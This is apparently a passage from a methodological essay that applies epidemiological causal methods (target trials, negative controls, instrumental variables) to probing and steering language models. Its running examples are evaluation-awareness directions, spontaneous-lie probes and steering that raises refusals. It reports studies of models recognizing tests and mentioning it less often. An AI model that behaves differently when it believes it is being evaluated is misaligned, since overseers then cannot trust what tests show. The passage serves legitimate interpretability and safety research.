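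Pragmatists can also learn a lot without identifying a mechanism if they choose tests whose results depend on which interpretation is right. For the arithmetic subspace, the informative examples are the problems the model gets wrong, because the correct answer then differs from the model's answer and researchers can test which one the subspace encodes.

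## What would it mean to emulate a randomized trial on a model?

To test what a direction represents, researchers have to decide what to compare, and a name like "evaluation-awareness direction" does not specify the comparison. When epidemiologists cannot run a randomized trial, they often write its protocol anyway and try to imitate each part with existing data. They call the imagined experiment the *target trial*. With a language model, researchers can often run the trial itself, and writing the protocol helps them see when they can.

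### The protocol of a target trial

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, explain the method with the question of whether taking estrogen plus progestin after menopause changes a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Their protocol has seven parts. The *eligibility criteria* admit women within five years of menopause who have never had cancer and have not used hormone therapy in the past two years. The *treatment strategies* are to start the therapy and stay on it unless certain illnesses occur, or not to take it at all. The *assignment* is random. *Follow-up* starts at assignment and lasts until breast cancer diagnosis, death, loss of contact or the end of five years. The *outcome* is a breast cancer diagnosis during follow-up. The *causal contrasts* are the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not a woman follows it, and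 the effect of actually following it. The *analysis plan* sets out how to estimate both effects.

To emulate this trial with insurance records, researchers find women who met the criteria, classify them by whether they started the therapy, and adjust for whatever made the two groups different. The adjustment fails if the records lack an important confounder. The rest of the protocol prevents mistakes that adjustment can't fix. For example, some earlier studies compared women who had already taken hormones for years with women who never had. No randomized trial could make that comparison, because researchers can't assign women to past hormone use. The therapy raises the risk of heart disease soon after women start it, so the long-term users may have included few of the women most susceptible to this harm. Hernán and Robins think this may be one reason those studies missed the early risk.

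*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) presents a 21-item checklist called TARGET. Researchers who follow it describe each part of the target trial and how they emulated it with their data. They also report the assumptions that identify each effect, the number of people excluded, and each group's characteristics at the start.

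### How closely emulations match real trials

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 pairs of an emulation and the real trial it imitated, nearly all of them about drugs. The correlation between their effect estimates was 0.58. In 79 percent of pairs, the two estimates differed by no more than chance could explain. About 95 percent would agree by that criterion if every emulation were an unbiased estimate of its trial's effect, but imprecise estimates can agree even when the emulation is biased. Among the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design more closely, the correlation was 0.83 and 87 percent agreed.

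An earlier project, RCT DUPLICATE, used insurance claims to emulate 32 trials, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials. According to Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*, the project's researchers registered every emulation in advance and matched patients on more than 120 possible confounders. But they had selected trials that looked feasible to emulate, and the results of 27 of the 29 trials that Köppe and colleagues analyzed were already public.

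These results may not apply to a typical emulation, which has no real trial to check it against. Wang and colleagues excluded 541 papers after reading them in full, 446 of them for this reason. Researchers who study language models, by contrast, could treat collected prompts as an emulation, run the randomized version on the same model, and measure how much the results differ. Doing this for properties they can assign would give them some idea of how far to trust the same adjustments when they can't assign the property.

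### A protocol for evaluation awareness

Suppose a paper claims that a direction $r$ tracks evaluation awareness. This could mean that the score along $r$ rises when a prompt describes a test, or that it rises whenever the model recognizes a test, even if the prompt doesn't describe one. A researcher can test the first interpretation by random assignment, with a protocol like the one below.

| Element | Entry |
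|---|---|
| Eligibility | Task texts from several sources that could plausibly occur in a test or in ordinary use. None of them helped to build the direction. |
| Treatment strategies | A description of the setting as an evaluation, or an equally long description of ordinary use. The researchers sample 40 wordings of each from a larger pool by several writers. Some evaluation wordings avoid the words "test" and "evaluation". As a second factor, the task appears either as a multiple-choice question or as a conversational request. |
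| Assignment | The unit is the task text. A computer randomly assigns each task a setting, a format and a wording. |
| Follow-up | From the start of the prompt to its last token, before the model writes anything. |
| Outcome | The score $r \cdot h$ at the last token, at a layer chosen beforehand on other texts. |
| Causal contrasts | The effect of the described setting, averaged over formats, and the effect of format, averaged over settings. |
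| Analysis | Differences between average scores, with standard errors that treat both tasks and wordings as samples. A table compares the length and vocabulary of the prompts in each group. |

The comparison group gets a description of ordinary use because a prompt with no description would also be shorter. Hernán and Robins similarly warn that confounding may be especially serious when a drug study compares a treatment with no treatment instead of with another treatment.

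The researchers could also run every task in all four combinations of setting and format, which would make random assignment of those two factors unnecessary. They would still need to sample the wordings. If the scores vary between wordings of the same description with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the effect varies between tasks with variance $\sigma_t^2$, then with $k$ wordings per setting and $n$ tasks the standard error is roughly

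$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma_w$ is half the effect, using one wording per setting gives a standard error of at least 71 percent of the effect, however many tasks the researchers add. With 40 wordings per setting, the first term contributes only 11 percent of the effect. Noël's 36 pairs of descriptions gave opposite trends with model size, which suggests that this variation can be large.

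Write $\bar{s}_{cf}$ for the average score with setting $c$ (1 for evaluation, 0 for ordinary use) and format $f$ (1 for multiple choice, 0 for conversation). The two contrasts are

$$\tau_{\text{setting}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar{s}_{11} - \bar{s}_{01}) + (\bar{s}_{10} - \bar{s}_{00})\right]$$

$$\tau_{\text{format}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar{s}_{11} - \bar{s}_{10}) + (\bar{s}_{01} - \bar{s}_{00})\right]$$

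The claim requires the setting effect to be clearly positive and much larger than the format effect. The same arithmetic on the percentages Devbunova reported for the usual probe gives a setting effect of about 2 points and a format effect of about 97, although those prompts also differed in source.

A positive result would not establish the second claim, that the direction follows the model's own recognition of a test. Medical trials have a similar problem when patients do not take the drug they were assigned. The *intention-to-treat* effect compares people by their assignment, and the *per-protocol* effect is what would happen if everybody complied. A prompt's description of the setting is like an assignment, and the model does not always recognize the setting as described. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to write a section sign when it recognized an evaluation, then told it that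 the interaction was an evaluation. This raised the share of answers with the sign from 5 to 94 percent on HarmBench, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 percent on a set of scenarios about misbehaving agents. Either the model did not recognize those scenarios as evaluations despite the description, or what it had learned about the sign did not generalize to such tasks.

### When researchers can run the trial

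Hernán and Robins turn to observational data when the trial they want is not feasible, ethical or timely. Those reasons rarely apply to a property that a researcher can write into a prompt, so there is usually little reason to emulate a trial of it instead of running one. Reading activations takes one pass through the network per prompt, so a trial with thousands of prompts may take minutes on a small model. Random assignment makes the groups exchangeable on average, and positivity holds because every format occurs with every setting. An emulation that used benchmark questions and chat logs would have to adjust for confounders to make the groups exchangeable, and the data might lack some of the needed combinations of format and setting.

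One objection is that assembled prompts are artificial, so a direction might respond to a sentence announcing a test but not to the cues that give away a real benchmark. This concern is serious because the directions that Donnelly and colleagues built from contrasting descriptions mostly predicted the section sign no better than chance. Researchers can respond by changing the eligibility criteria and treatment strategies while keeping random assignment. For example, they can take tasks from real conversations and vary a cue such as a list of answer options instead of an announcement.

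Some properties, such as sentiment and formality, run through a whole text, so researchers cannot vary them by swapping one part of the prompt. For these, the equivalent of the trial is a set of texts, each paired with a rewritten version that differs only in the target concept. But rewrites usually change other things too, as described in the second section.

### Rewriting a text twice

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attribute that should have no effect on a reward model: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review, with typos in 30 percent of its words, had a reward of −7.6. A language model rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing the two versions makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by 2 points. But the versions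 also differ in typos, so the comparison is still confounded even though both come from the same review.

Reber and colleagues then had the model rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite also had a reward of −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. Over the full set of reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly biased. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

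An example shows what happens when the effects of the unrequested changes do not simply add to everything else, as the method assumes. Let $T$ be the target concept and let $N$ be 1 if the text has typos, and suppose the score is

$$s = aT + bN + cTN$$

In a text that has both the concept and typos, the true effect of the concept is $a + c$, where $a$ is its effect in clean text and $c$ is the additional effect it has when typos are present. One rewrite removes both the concept and the typos, so comparing it with the original gives $a + b + c$, where $b$ is the effect of the typos alone. Two rewrites compare a clean text that has the concept with a clean text that lacks it, which gives $a$. If $c$ is not zero, double rewriting therefore changes which texts are eligible for the trial and estimates a real effect, but for tidy text written by a language model.

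The unrequested changes may also depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the language model adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a text positive and removes them whenever it makes one negative. The positive and negative rewrites then differ in punctuation as well as sentiment, and this difference does not cancel. Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the estimate changes as a nuisance attribute becomes more strongly correlated with the target in the original data. That check would not detect the exclamation marks, because the rewriter adds the same bias regardless of the original data. A better safeguard is to compare the two sets of rewrites on punctuation, length and other measurable attributes, as medical trials compare their groups at the start. Using several rewriting models with different instructions and screening the edits for other changes, as Klein did, would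 also help.

In tests of several leading reward models, simple comparisons of collected texts gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller estimates of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues did not try the method on activations. The same procedure can be applied to a probe's score, since it is a single number like a reward, but it is unknown whether the method's assumptions hold there.

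### Properties that nobody can assign

Some properties, such as spontaneous deception, arise from the model's own processing, and nobody can write them into a prompt. Under the TARGET checklist, researchers should describe each treatment strategy in enough detail for somebody to carry it out, and "deceive the user spontaneously" fails this requirement. A model that lies because a prompt told it to is following an instruction, and von Klinski and colleagues found that lie detectors confuse lying with whether the model complies. Researchers can still assign something that comes earlier, such as an incentive to lie, and treat the lie as an outcome. But to learn how activations differ between spontaneous lies and honest answers, they have to compare answers in which the model happened to lie with answers in which it happened to be honest.

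To emulate that comparison, researchers would first decide which prompts are eligible. They might include prompts that give the model a reason to mislead, on questions it answers correctly without one. They would match the prompts on topic, stakes and persona, and set time zero, the start of follow-up, at the last token before the answer. They should not select texts by what happens after time zero. If they keep only conversations in which the model maintained a lie for several turns, they leave out those in which it lied once and then corrected itself, much as the hormone studies left out women whom the therapy had harmed early.

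Random sampling of tokens can sometimes replace matching. If a model lies in some answers to a prompt and tells the truth in others, comparing these answers holds the prompt fixed. However, the activations at the end of the prompt are then identical, so any difference a probe finds must come from the words of the answers. A false answer may also be less probable than a true one or have a different tone.

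Spontaneous evaluation awareness is hard even to measure. A dataset's label does not show whether the model recognized a particular prompt as a test, and asking the model changes the input. Donnelly and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 identified more evaluations than Opus 4.5 when testers asked it afterward (45.5 percent against 12.5) but less often mentioned without being asked that it was being evaluated (2.3 percent against 11.0). An emulation that classified conversations by one measure could reach the opposite conclusion from one that used the other.

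Researchers with logged conversations don't always need to emulate a trial, because they can run one if they have access to the model. To learn how a user's angry reply affects a model's activations, they can take real conversations up to a given turn as the eligible cases, randomly assign the next message to be angry or calm, and run the model on both. Emulation is necessary if nobody can rerun the model, or if the question is about how whole conversations unfold. Each turn can then serve as a separate time zero, as Hernán and Robins suggest for women who remain eligible for years, provided the standard errors account for repeated use of the same conversation. Researchers need special methods to adjust for later messages, because an angry reply may be a response to what the model said earlier.

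Differences between training runs are harder to study because the unit is the whole run. If two models differ in their training data, testing them on 10,000 prompts measures the difference between those two models precisely, but it still compares only two units. Researchers can randomly assign training data to many small models, or to many fine-tuned copies of a single model. With frontier models this costs too much, and developers change the data, size and training method together.

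Nobody appears to have published a target trial emulation about a model's internal activations. The closest recent work uses language models in medical emulations. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *Information Set Emulation*, propose rules for using patient information that a language model extracts from health records. A "frailty" score from a discharge summary may look like a measure of the patient's condition before treatment but reflect the outcome. They therefore exclude from the main estimate any feature that might reflect events after treatment began. The same rule would be useful for probing. If a language model labels the stakes of a conversation after reading the whole transcript, its label may depend on whether the answer was a lie, and adjusting for that label could introduce bias.

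A protocol can also show that a study should not make a causal claim. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, say this may be the right conclusion when the data lack measurements of key confounders, positivity fails or the treatment has no clear starting point. Positivity fails in Sahoo and colleagues' study because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark. Filling in the protocol's assignment row would have revealed this before they computed any activations.

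### What papers disclose about their assumptions

Two audits suggest that interpretability papers often leave the basis of their causal claims unstated. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and rated each claim twice on Pearl's scale, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording asserted. They judged that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence. In one common mismatch, authors described the result of a patching experiment as "the circuit" for a behavior, when the experiment had shown only that changing certain components affects that behavior.

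This was a pilot study, and its result depends on how it classified verbs. Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, but many researchers use it only to mean that a probe can read the information. They acknowledge this and attribute the gap to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. Researchers could have meant far fewer than half of the claims in the counterfactual sense.

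In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed some. Five papers used a measure of success, such as a large patching effect, to support a causal claim without saying what would make it sufficient, and three more did so in part. The two that did not were about how such methods fail, and one of these was by Makelov and colleagues. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

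A second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no dedicated sections. This adds almost no evidence, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which probably wouldn't have revealed a dedicated section even if every paper had one. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a measure of success for an argument about identification. The coders agreed only moderately on this, and even less on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

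Medicine has had similar problems even with an established framework. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 200 emulation studies, of which only 58 percent fully described their protocols. Some journals now ask for fuller reporting, and *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that *PLOS Medicine* wants new emulation studies to follow TARGET.

Lin and Liu propose that machine-learning conferences add a five-part rule to their submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that identifies the effect, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. They would also explain how a failed assumption would change their conclusions. For the evaluation direction, the strategy is random assignment,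 and one assumption is that the score responds to the described setting rather than to particular words. Researchers could test this with the wordings that avoid "test" and "evaluation". If the effect disappeared, the direction would be one for those words.

Lin and Liu say the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so researchers who regard interpretability as engineering and see no need for causal assumptions can describe their results without such language. They also recognize that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones. A completed protocol would help, because it requires details that readers can check, such as how many wordings the researchers sampled and when they chose the layer.

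## Can negative controls expose confounding?

Even a study with a careful protocol can have a confounder that nobody measured. One way to look for it is to repeat the analysis in a setting where the effect of interest cannot exist. If the analysis still finds an effect, something else must be producing it.

Suppose more people die on days with more air pollution, but the weather might affect both. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes two checks for such a study. One replaces the outcome with deaths on the day before, which today's pollution cannot have caused. The other replaces the exposure with pollution on the day after, which cannot have caused today's deaths. If an association remains in either check, the weather may also explain the original result. Pollution levels on neighboring days are also correlated,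 so the researchers would have to adjust for that first.

### What makes a control valid

Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularized the term *negative control* among epidemiologists in 2010. In a study of pollution's effect on daily deaths, the previous day's deaths are a *negative control outcome*, and the next day's pollution is a *negative control exposure*. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their two conditions, that the control must lack the causal effect in question and share the suspected bias. The day's winning lottery number meets the first condition, since pollution doesn't affect it. But the weather doesn't affect it either, so it can't reveal confounding by weather.

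Researchers can't test whether a negative control shares the bias they are looking for, and they rarely defend that assumption. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. In 43.5 percent of the papers, researchers did not specify which type of bias they were looking for. They explained why the control should share that bias in only 4.3 percent.

Even a well-chosen control can be misleading. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that an unexpected association may come from measurement error or how people entered the study rather than confounding. A control can also show no association because two biases cancel. Suppose one confounder raises the control outcome by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, while the first raises the main outcome by 10 points and the second raises it by 5. The control then shows no bias, but the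 main estimate is 15 points too high.

In a steering study, the suspected bias is usually inside the vector. With 90 percent agreement between target and nuisance, the difference of means is $v = a_T + 0.8a_N$, as derived earlier. A useful control keeps $a_N$ and leaves out $a_T$. It could be a vector built from the nuisance alone, or an outcome that the nuisance should change and the target should not. Most controls in interpretability research have a different purpose:

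| Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe's score comes from overfitting or a leak between training and test data |
| Control task with random labels for each word | The probe is powerful enough to memorize the task |
| Untrained network | The result does not depend on what the network learned |
| Random direction | Any direction, or any push of the same size, would do as well |
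| Vector built from the nuisance alone | The nuisance can produce the effect |
| Outcome that only the nuisance should change | The vector contains the nuisance |

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from the activations or learns the task by itself. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The network was trained before these tags existed, so they reasoned that a probe could predict them only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags.

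On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent accurate on random tags. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on real parts of speech and accuracy on random tags *selectivity*. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the neural network's was 4.5. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) but more selective (31.4 points).

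Researchers disagree about what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting the model scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only about 20 points below its real score. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since activations that clearly identify each word make any word-based label easier to learn.

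Shuffling labels across the whole dataset does not detect ordinary confounding. Suppose a probe for occupation reads only gender, and gender matches occupation in 90 percent of a balanced set of biographies. The probe is right 90 percent of the time on the real labels and 50 percent of the time on the shuffled ones. Its selectivity, the difference between these scores, is 40 points, which looks excellent. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels separately among men and among women, gender still predicts the shuffled labels 90 percent of the time, so the probe's selectivity falls to zero.

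*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses shuffled labels as a negative control. Its probes predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing only an activation's position. The control preserves this shortcut by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore doesn't explain their performance, although some other difference among activations at the same position could.

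The method needs cases where the label changes while the nuisance stays the same. In Sahoo and colleagues' study of three kinds of reasoning, every problem from a given benchmark had the same label. Shuffling labels within a benchmark would therefore change nothing, and selectivity would be zero whatever the probe had learned.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after that study, describes a similar test in which a simple probe on BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. Random layers scramble information about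 words without destroying it, so a probe can still learn which patterns go with words like "terrible".

A larger test compared trained BERT with 100 random versions on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much part-of-speech information is already available from the words themselves, so the other layers may still contain it.

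A different kind of randomization tests what the later layers add to the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the embeddings explained about 45 percent of the variance in places' coordinates. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomized everything after them, the figure fell to about 38 percent by the last layer. Probes on the trained network's last layers explained clearly more than 38 percent. Randomizing the whole network would have tested whether training mattered at all, but could not have separated the later layers' contribution from the embeddings'.

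An untrained network shares some confounders with the trained one because both receive the same texts. If a probe separates two classes equally well on either network, it may need only surface cues such as particular words. But a trained network also computes attributes that are hard to read from an untrained one, perhaps including tone. A probe meant to detect lies could therefore outperform probes on every untrained network by detecting tone instead.

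### Random directions

Even a meaningless direction gets an evaluation-awareness score above zero, because the score is the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer. To find out how far above, Noël used 204 pairs of prompts that Manek had released, and chose at random which prompt in each pair to treat as the evaluation. The resulting direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(a_i - b_i)$$

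where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two activations in pair $i$, and each $s_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A difference that all the pairs have in common averages out, so the direction carries no systematic information about evaluation.

Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts, with no record of which produced the published scores. Noël tested four models with both layouts. Across these eight cases, the random-label directions reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published score, exceeding it in two. The smallest model's published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the random-label average with one layout (0.148) and 0.18 above it with the other (0.206). None of the four models had a published score more than two standard deviations above the random-label average under both layouts. Noël cautions that these results don't show that the directions are empty.

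The result also depends on the type of random direction used as a control. In Noël's data, the real directions scored below random vectors in six of seven models, but below random-label directions in only three. The random vectors varied more from layer to layer, which gave them more chances to score high at some layer.

A direction that outperforms these controls may still be confounded. Random signs cancel the nuisance along with the target, so the nuisance remains only in the real direction and can explain why it performs better.

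### The steering test by Sahoo and colleagues

Sahoo and colleagues also tried to steer Qwen3-14B from one kind of reasoning toward another, using at most 15 problems that the model had previously got wrong. Steering along the difference of means between the two kinds of reasoning corrected 40.0 percent of them. But any push that changes wrong answers will make some of them right, and steering with 20 random vectors of the same length corrected 31.7 percent on average.

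The p-value is the probability that the targeted direction would rank this high among the random ones if it were no different from them. With $N$ random directions, of which $k$ do at least as well as the targeted one, it is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the targeted direction itself. Here five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, so $p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286$. The p-value could fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if the targeted direction beat all 20, which would give the smallest possible value, $1/21 = 0.048$. A tie with just one of them would give $2/21 = 0.095$.

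The test is too small to support Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the directions have no functional link to the kind of reasoning. With 15 problems, the reported percentages correspond to 6 corrections for the targeted direction and an average of 4.75 for the random ones. Suppose each random direction has a 31.7 percent chance of correcting each problem, independently of the others. A targeted direction that corrected half of all such problems would reach $p < 0.05$ only about 29 percent of the time. Adding more random directions would allow smaller p-values, but the study would also need more problems.

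The outcome was also indirect, because a vector could change how a model reasons without improving its answers. The researchers did measure shifts in the kind of reasoning, and they describe them as comparable for targeted and random directions. Adding two opposing vectors at once made the text incoherent every time, but so did adding random pairs, so that test can't distinguish targeted vectors from random ones.

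A significant result would not have ruled out confounding either. The activations in this experiment have 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{5120} = 0.014$ with any given direction, including the target and the nuisance. A vector that worked entirely through the format of the benchmarks could therefore easily outperform all 20 random directions.

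### A full set of controls for one study

Suppose researchers steer a model with the difference in mean activations between benchmark questions and chatbot messages, and the model refuses more borderline requests. They conclude that it becomes more cautious when it recognizes a test. Format is the obvious confounder. A control based on Devbunova's prompts would be to steer with a vector for format alone, computed as the difference in mean activations between ShareGPT messages in benchmark format and the same messages in their original form.

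| Control | Expected if the claim is right | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run the steering code with a vector of zeros | No change in refusals | A bug, or variation between runs |
| Add 199 random vectors and 199 shuffled-label vectors, all as long as $v$ | Less change than with $v$ | A push of this size, or any contrast between these prompts, has a similar effect |
| Add the format vector | Little change in refusals | Format explains some or all of the effect |
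| Add $v$ and count answers to open questions that consist of an option letter | Little change | $v$ contains format |
| Add $v$ plus a known amount of the format vector | More option-letter answers | The option-letter check would miss contamination of this size |
| Announce a test in the prompt | More refusals | The model missed the announcement, or does not become more cautious in tests |
| Add an equally long neutral sentence instead | Less change than with the announcement | Extra text alone affects refusals |
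| Add the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues | Many more refusals | The steering code or the measure of refusal may not work |
| Raise the probability of words that begin a refusal | Many more refusals | The measure of refusal does not work |

The neutral sentence is a *placebo edit*, which alters the text about as much as the real edit does but changes neither the target nor the suspected nuisance. Klein's synonym replacements were also placebo edits. Such an edit can still have an effect, and Hunter and colleagues make the same point about a study of caffeine and blood pressure. Sitting quietly should change nothing, but decaffeinated coffee may raise blood pressure slightly because drinking any fluid can. Decaffeinated coffee is still the better comparison for isolating the effect of caffeine. Similarly, the researchers should compare the announcement of a test with the neutral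 sentence as well as the original prompt.

The last two rows are *positive controls*, where the researchers already expect an effect. Raising the probability of a refusal's opening words works through a known mechanism because it acts directly on the output. Positive controls can reveal biases toward zero, which negative controls often fail to detect. If a judge misses half of all refusals, every measured effect shrinks by half, but an effect of zero stays at zero. The mixture of $v$ and the format vector is a positive control that tests another control, because the researchers know exactly how much of the format vector they added.

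The two format controls are the most informative about confounding, and one can show an effect when the other doesn't. If $v$ produces more option-letter answers but the format vector doesn't affect refusals, $v$ probably contains a format component that doesn't cause its main effect. If the format vector raises refusals nearly as much as $v$ does, the claim about recognizing tests is seriously weakened.

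But a model may treat a message in benchmark format as a test. The format vector would then contain the target as well as the nuisance, and would fail the first condition for a negative control. An increase in refusals could come from the format itself or from the model treating the message as a test. The option-letter outcome has the same weakness, because recognizing a test might make a model answer with a letter. A second vector, for a layout that tests rarely use, would help distinguish these explanations.

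The researchers should decide in advance what counts as no effect, as Bots and colleagues recommend. They might require the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie between −3 and 3 percentage points, because a difference could fail to reach significance when a study has too few prompts. They should also report each control separately, since a positive bias and a negative one can cancel out when averaged.

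### Correcting the bias

Controls can sometimes correct an estimate as well as cast doubt on it. Suppose $v$ raises refusals by 30 points and option-letter answers by 16. Subtracting 16 from 30 would assume that the bias is the same size for both outcomes, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that it need not be. The format vector can show how the sizes compare. For example, it might raise refusals by 25 points and option-letter answers by 20.

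Write $\Delta_v Y$ and $\Delta_v Z$ for the effects of $v$ on refusals and option-letter answers, and $\Delta_f Y$ and $\Delta_f Z$ for those of the format vector. The part of the main effect that does not come from format is

$$\Delta_v Y - \frac{\Delta_v Z}{\Delta_f Z}\,\Delta_f Y = 30 - \frac{16}{20}\times 25 = 10$$

The ratio 16/20 estimates how much of the format vector is in $v$. By that estimate, format accounts for 20 of the 30 points. The related *double negative control* approach in epidemiology also combines a control exposure with a control outcome.

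The calculation assumes that effects are additive, that the format vector contains none of the target, and that recognizing a test doesn't itself change the option-letter answers. Even small violations of these assumptions can affect the estimate. If recognizing a test caused 4 of the 16 points, the ratio should have been 12/20, and the corrected effect would be 15 instead of 10. The effect of a second confounder that raised refusals without changing option-letter answers would remain entirely in the estimate. Rebuilding $v$ from balanced prompts is usually safer when suitable texts exist. The correction is more useful when researchers have only someone else's vector.

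Other correction methods seem less suitable for steering. One uses only a control outcome, but for most outcomes it assumes that the treatment affects everybody equally. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that its error grows as individual effects vary more. Steering effects can vary widely between prompts. Yuan and Vlachos found that the same vector helped with contradictions and hurt entailments.

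Another method uses many negative controls to estimate the distribution of effects a study finds when there is no true effect. Researchers then compare the main result with that distribution instead of with zero. The original demonstration used 37 control exposures in one drug study and 67 in another. Noël's comparison with random-label directions is similar in form, but those directions can't calibrate for confounding because they don't contain the confounder. Vectors for many nuisance attributes, such as length, topic and tone, would be more relevant, but the calibration would work only if those attributes covered the kinds of bias in $v$.

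## Could instrumental variables identify effects inside a model?

Negative controls can correct an estimate only if they share its bias. An *instrument* is a source of variation in the treatment that is related to the outcome only through the treatment, and it can remove confounding that nobody has measured or thought of. The economist Joshua Angrist used one in 1990 to study how military service affects earnings. Men who choose to serve differ from other men in ways that also affect what they earn, but during the Vietnam War a lottery helped determine which men the army drafted. Angrist could therefore compare the later earnings of men with low and high lottery numbers instead of comparing volunteers with everyone else.

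### Three conditions and a ratio

*Relevance* requires the instrument to change the treatment. A low lottery number did this by making service more likely. *Independence* requires that the instrument share no cause with the outcome, which a random draw ensures. *Exclusion* requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the treatment. The lottery would violate exclusion if some men stayed in college to avoid the draft, because education also affects earnings.

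Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they have to argue for exclusion and independence, and neither of these implies the other. *Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (2026) gives the example of an encouragement that satisfies exclusion because it has no direct effect on the outcome, but violates independence because it goes to people partly according to their motivation.

Suppose the outcome is $Y = \beta X + U$, where $X$ is the treatment and $U$ stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The covariance of $Y$ with the instrument $Z$ is then

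$$\operatorname{cov}(Z,Y) = \beta\operatorname{cov}(Z,X) + \operatorname{cov}(Z,U)$$

Independence and exclusion make the last term zero, and relevance allows us to divide by $\operatorname{cov}(Z,X)$. The result is the *Wald ratio*:

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(Z,Y)}{\operatorname{cov}(Z,X)}$$

If $Z$ has only two values, this is the effect of $Z$ on the average outcome divided by its effect on the average treatment.

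For a numerical example, let $Z$ and $U$ be independent with variance 1, and let

$$X = 0.5Z + U, \qquad Y = 0.3X + U$$

The true effect of $X$ is 0.3. Ordinary regression divides $\operatorname{cov}(X,Y) = 1.375$ by $\operatorname{var}(X) = 1.25$ and gives 1.1, which is too high because $U$ raises both $X$ and $Y$. The instrumental-variable estimate is $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$, but its standard error is five times as large as that of ordinary regression, so matching regression's precision would take 25 times as much data.

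Now let $Z$ also have a direct effect of 0.1 on $Y$. The ratio becomes $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, so this small violation of exclusion raises the estimate by two thirds. In general, the error is the direct effect divided by the instrument's effect on the treatment, so it is larger when the instrument is weak. If $Z$ changed $X$ by only 0.1 per unit instead of 0.5, the same direct effect would raise the estimate to 1.3, the same as ordinary regression would give.

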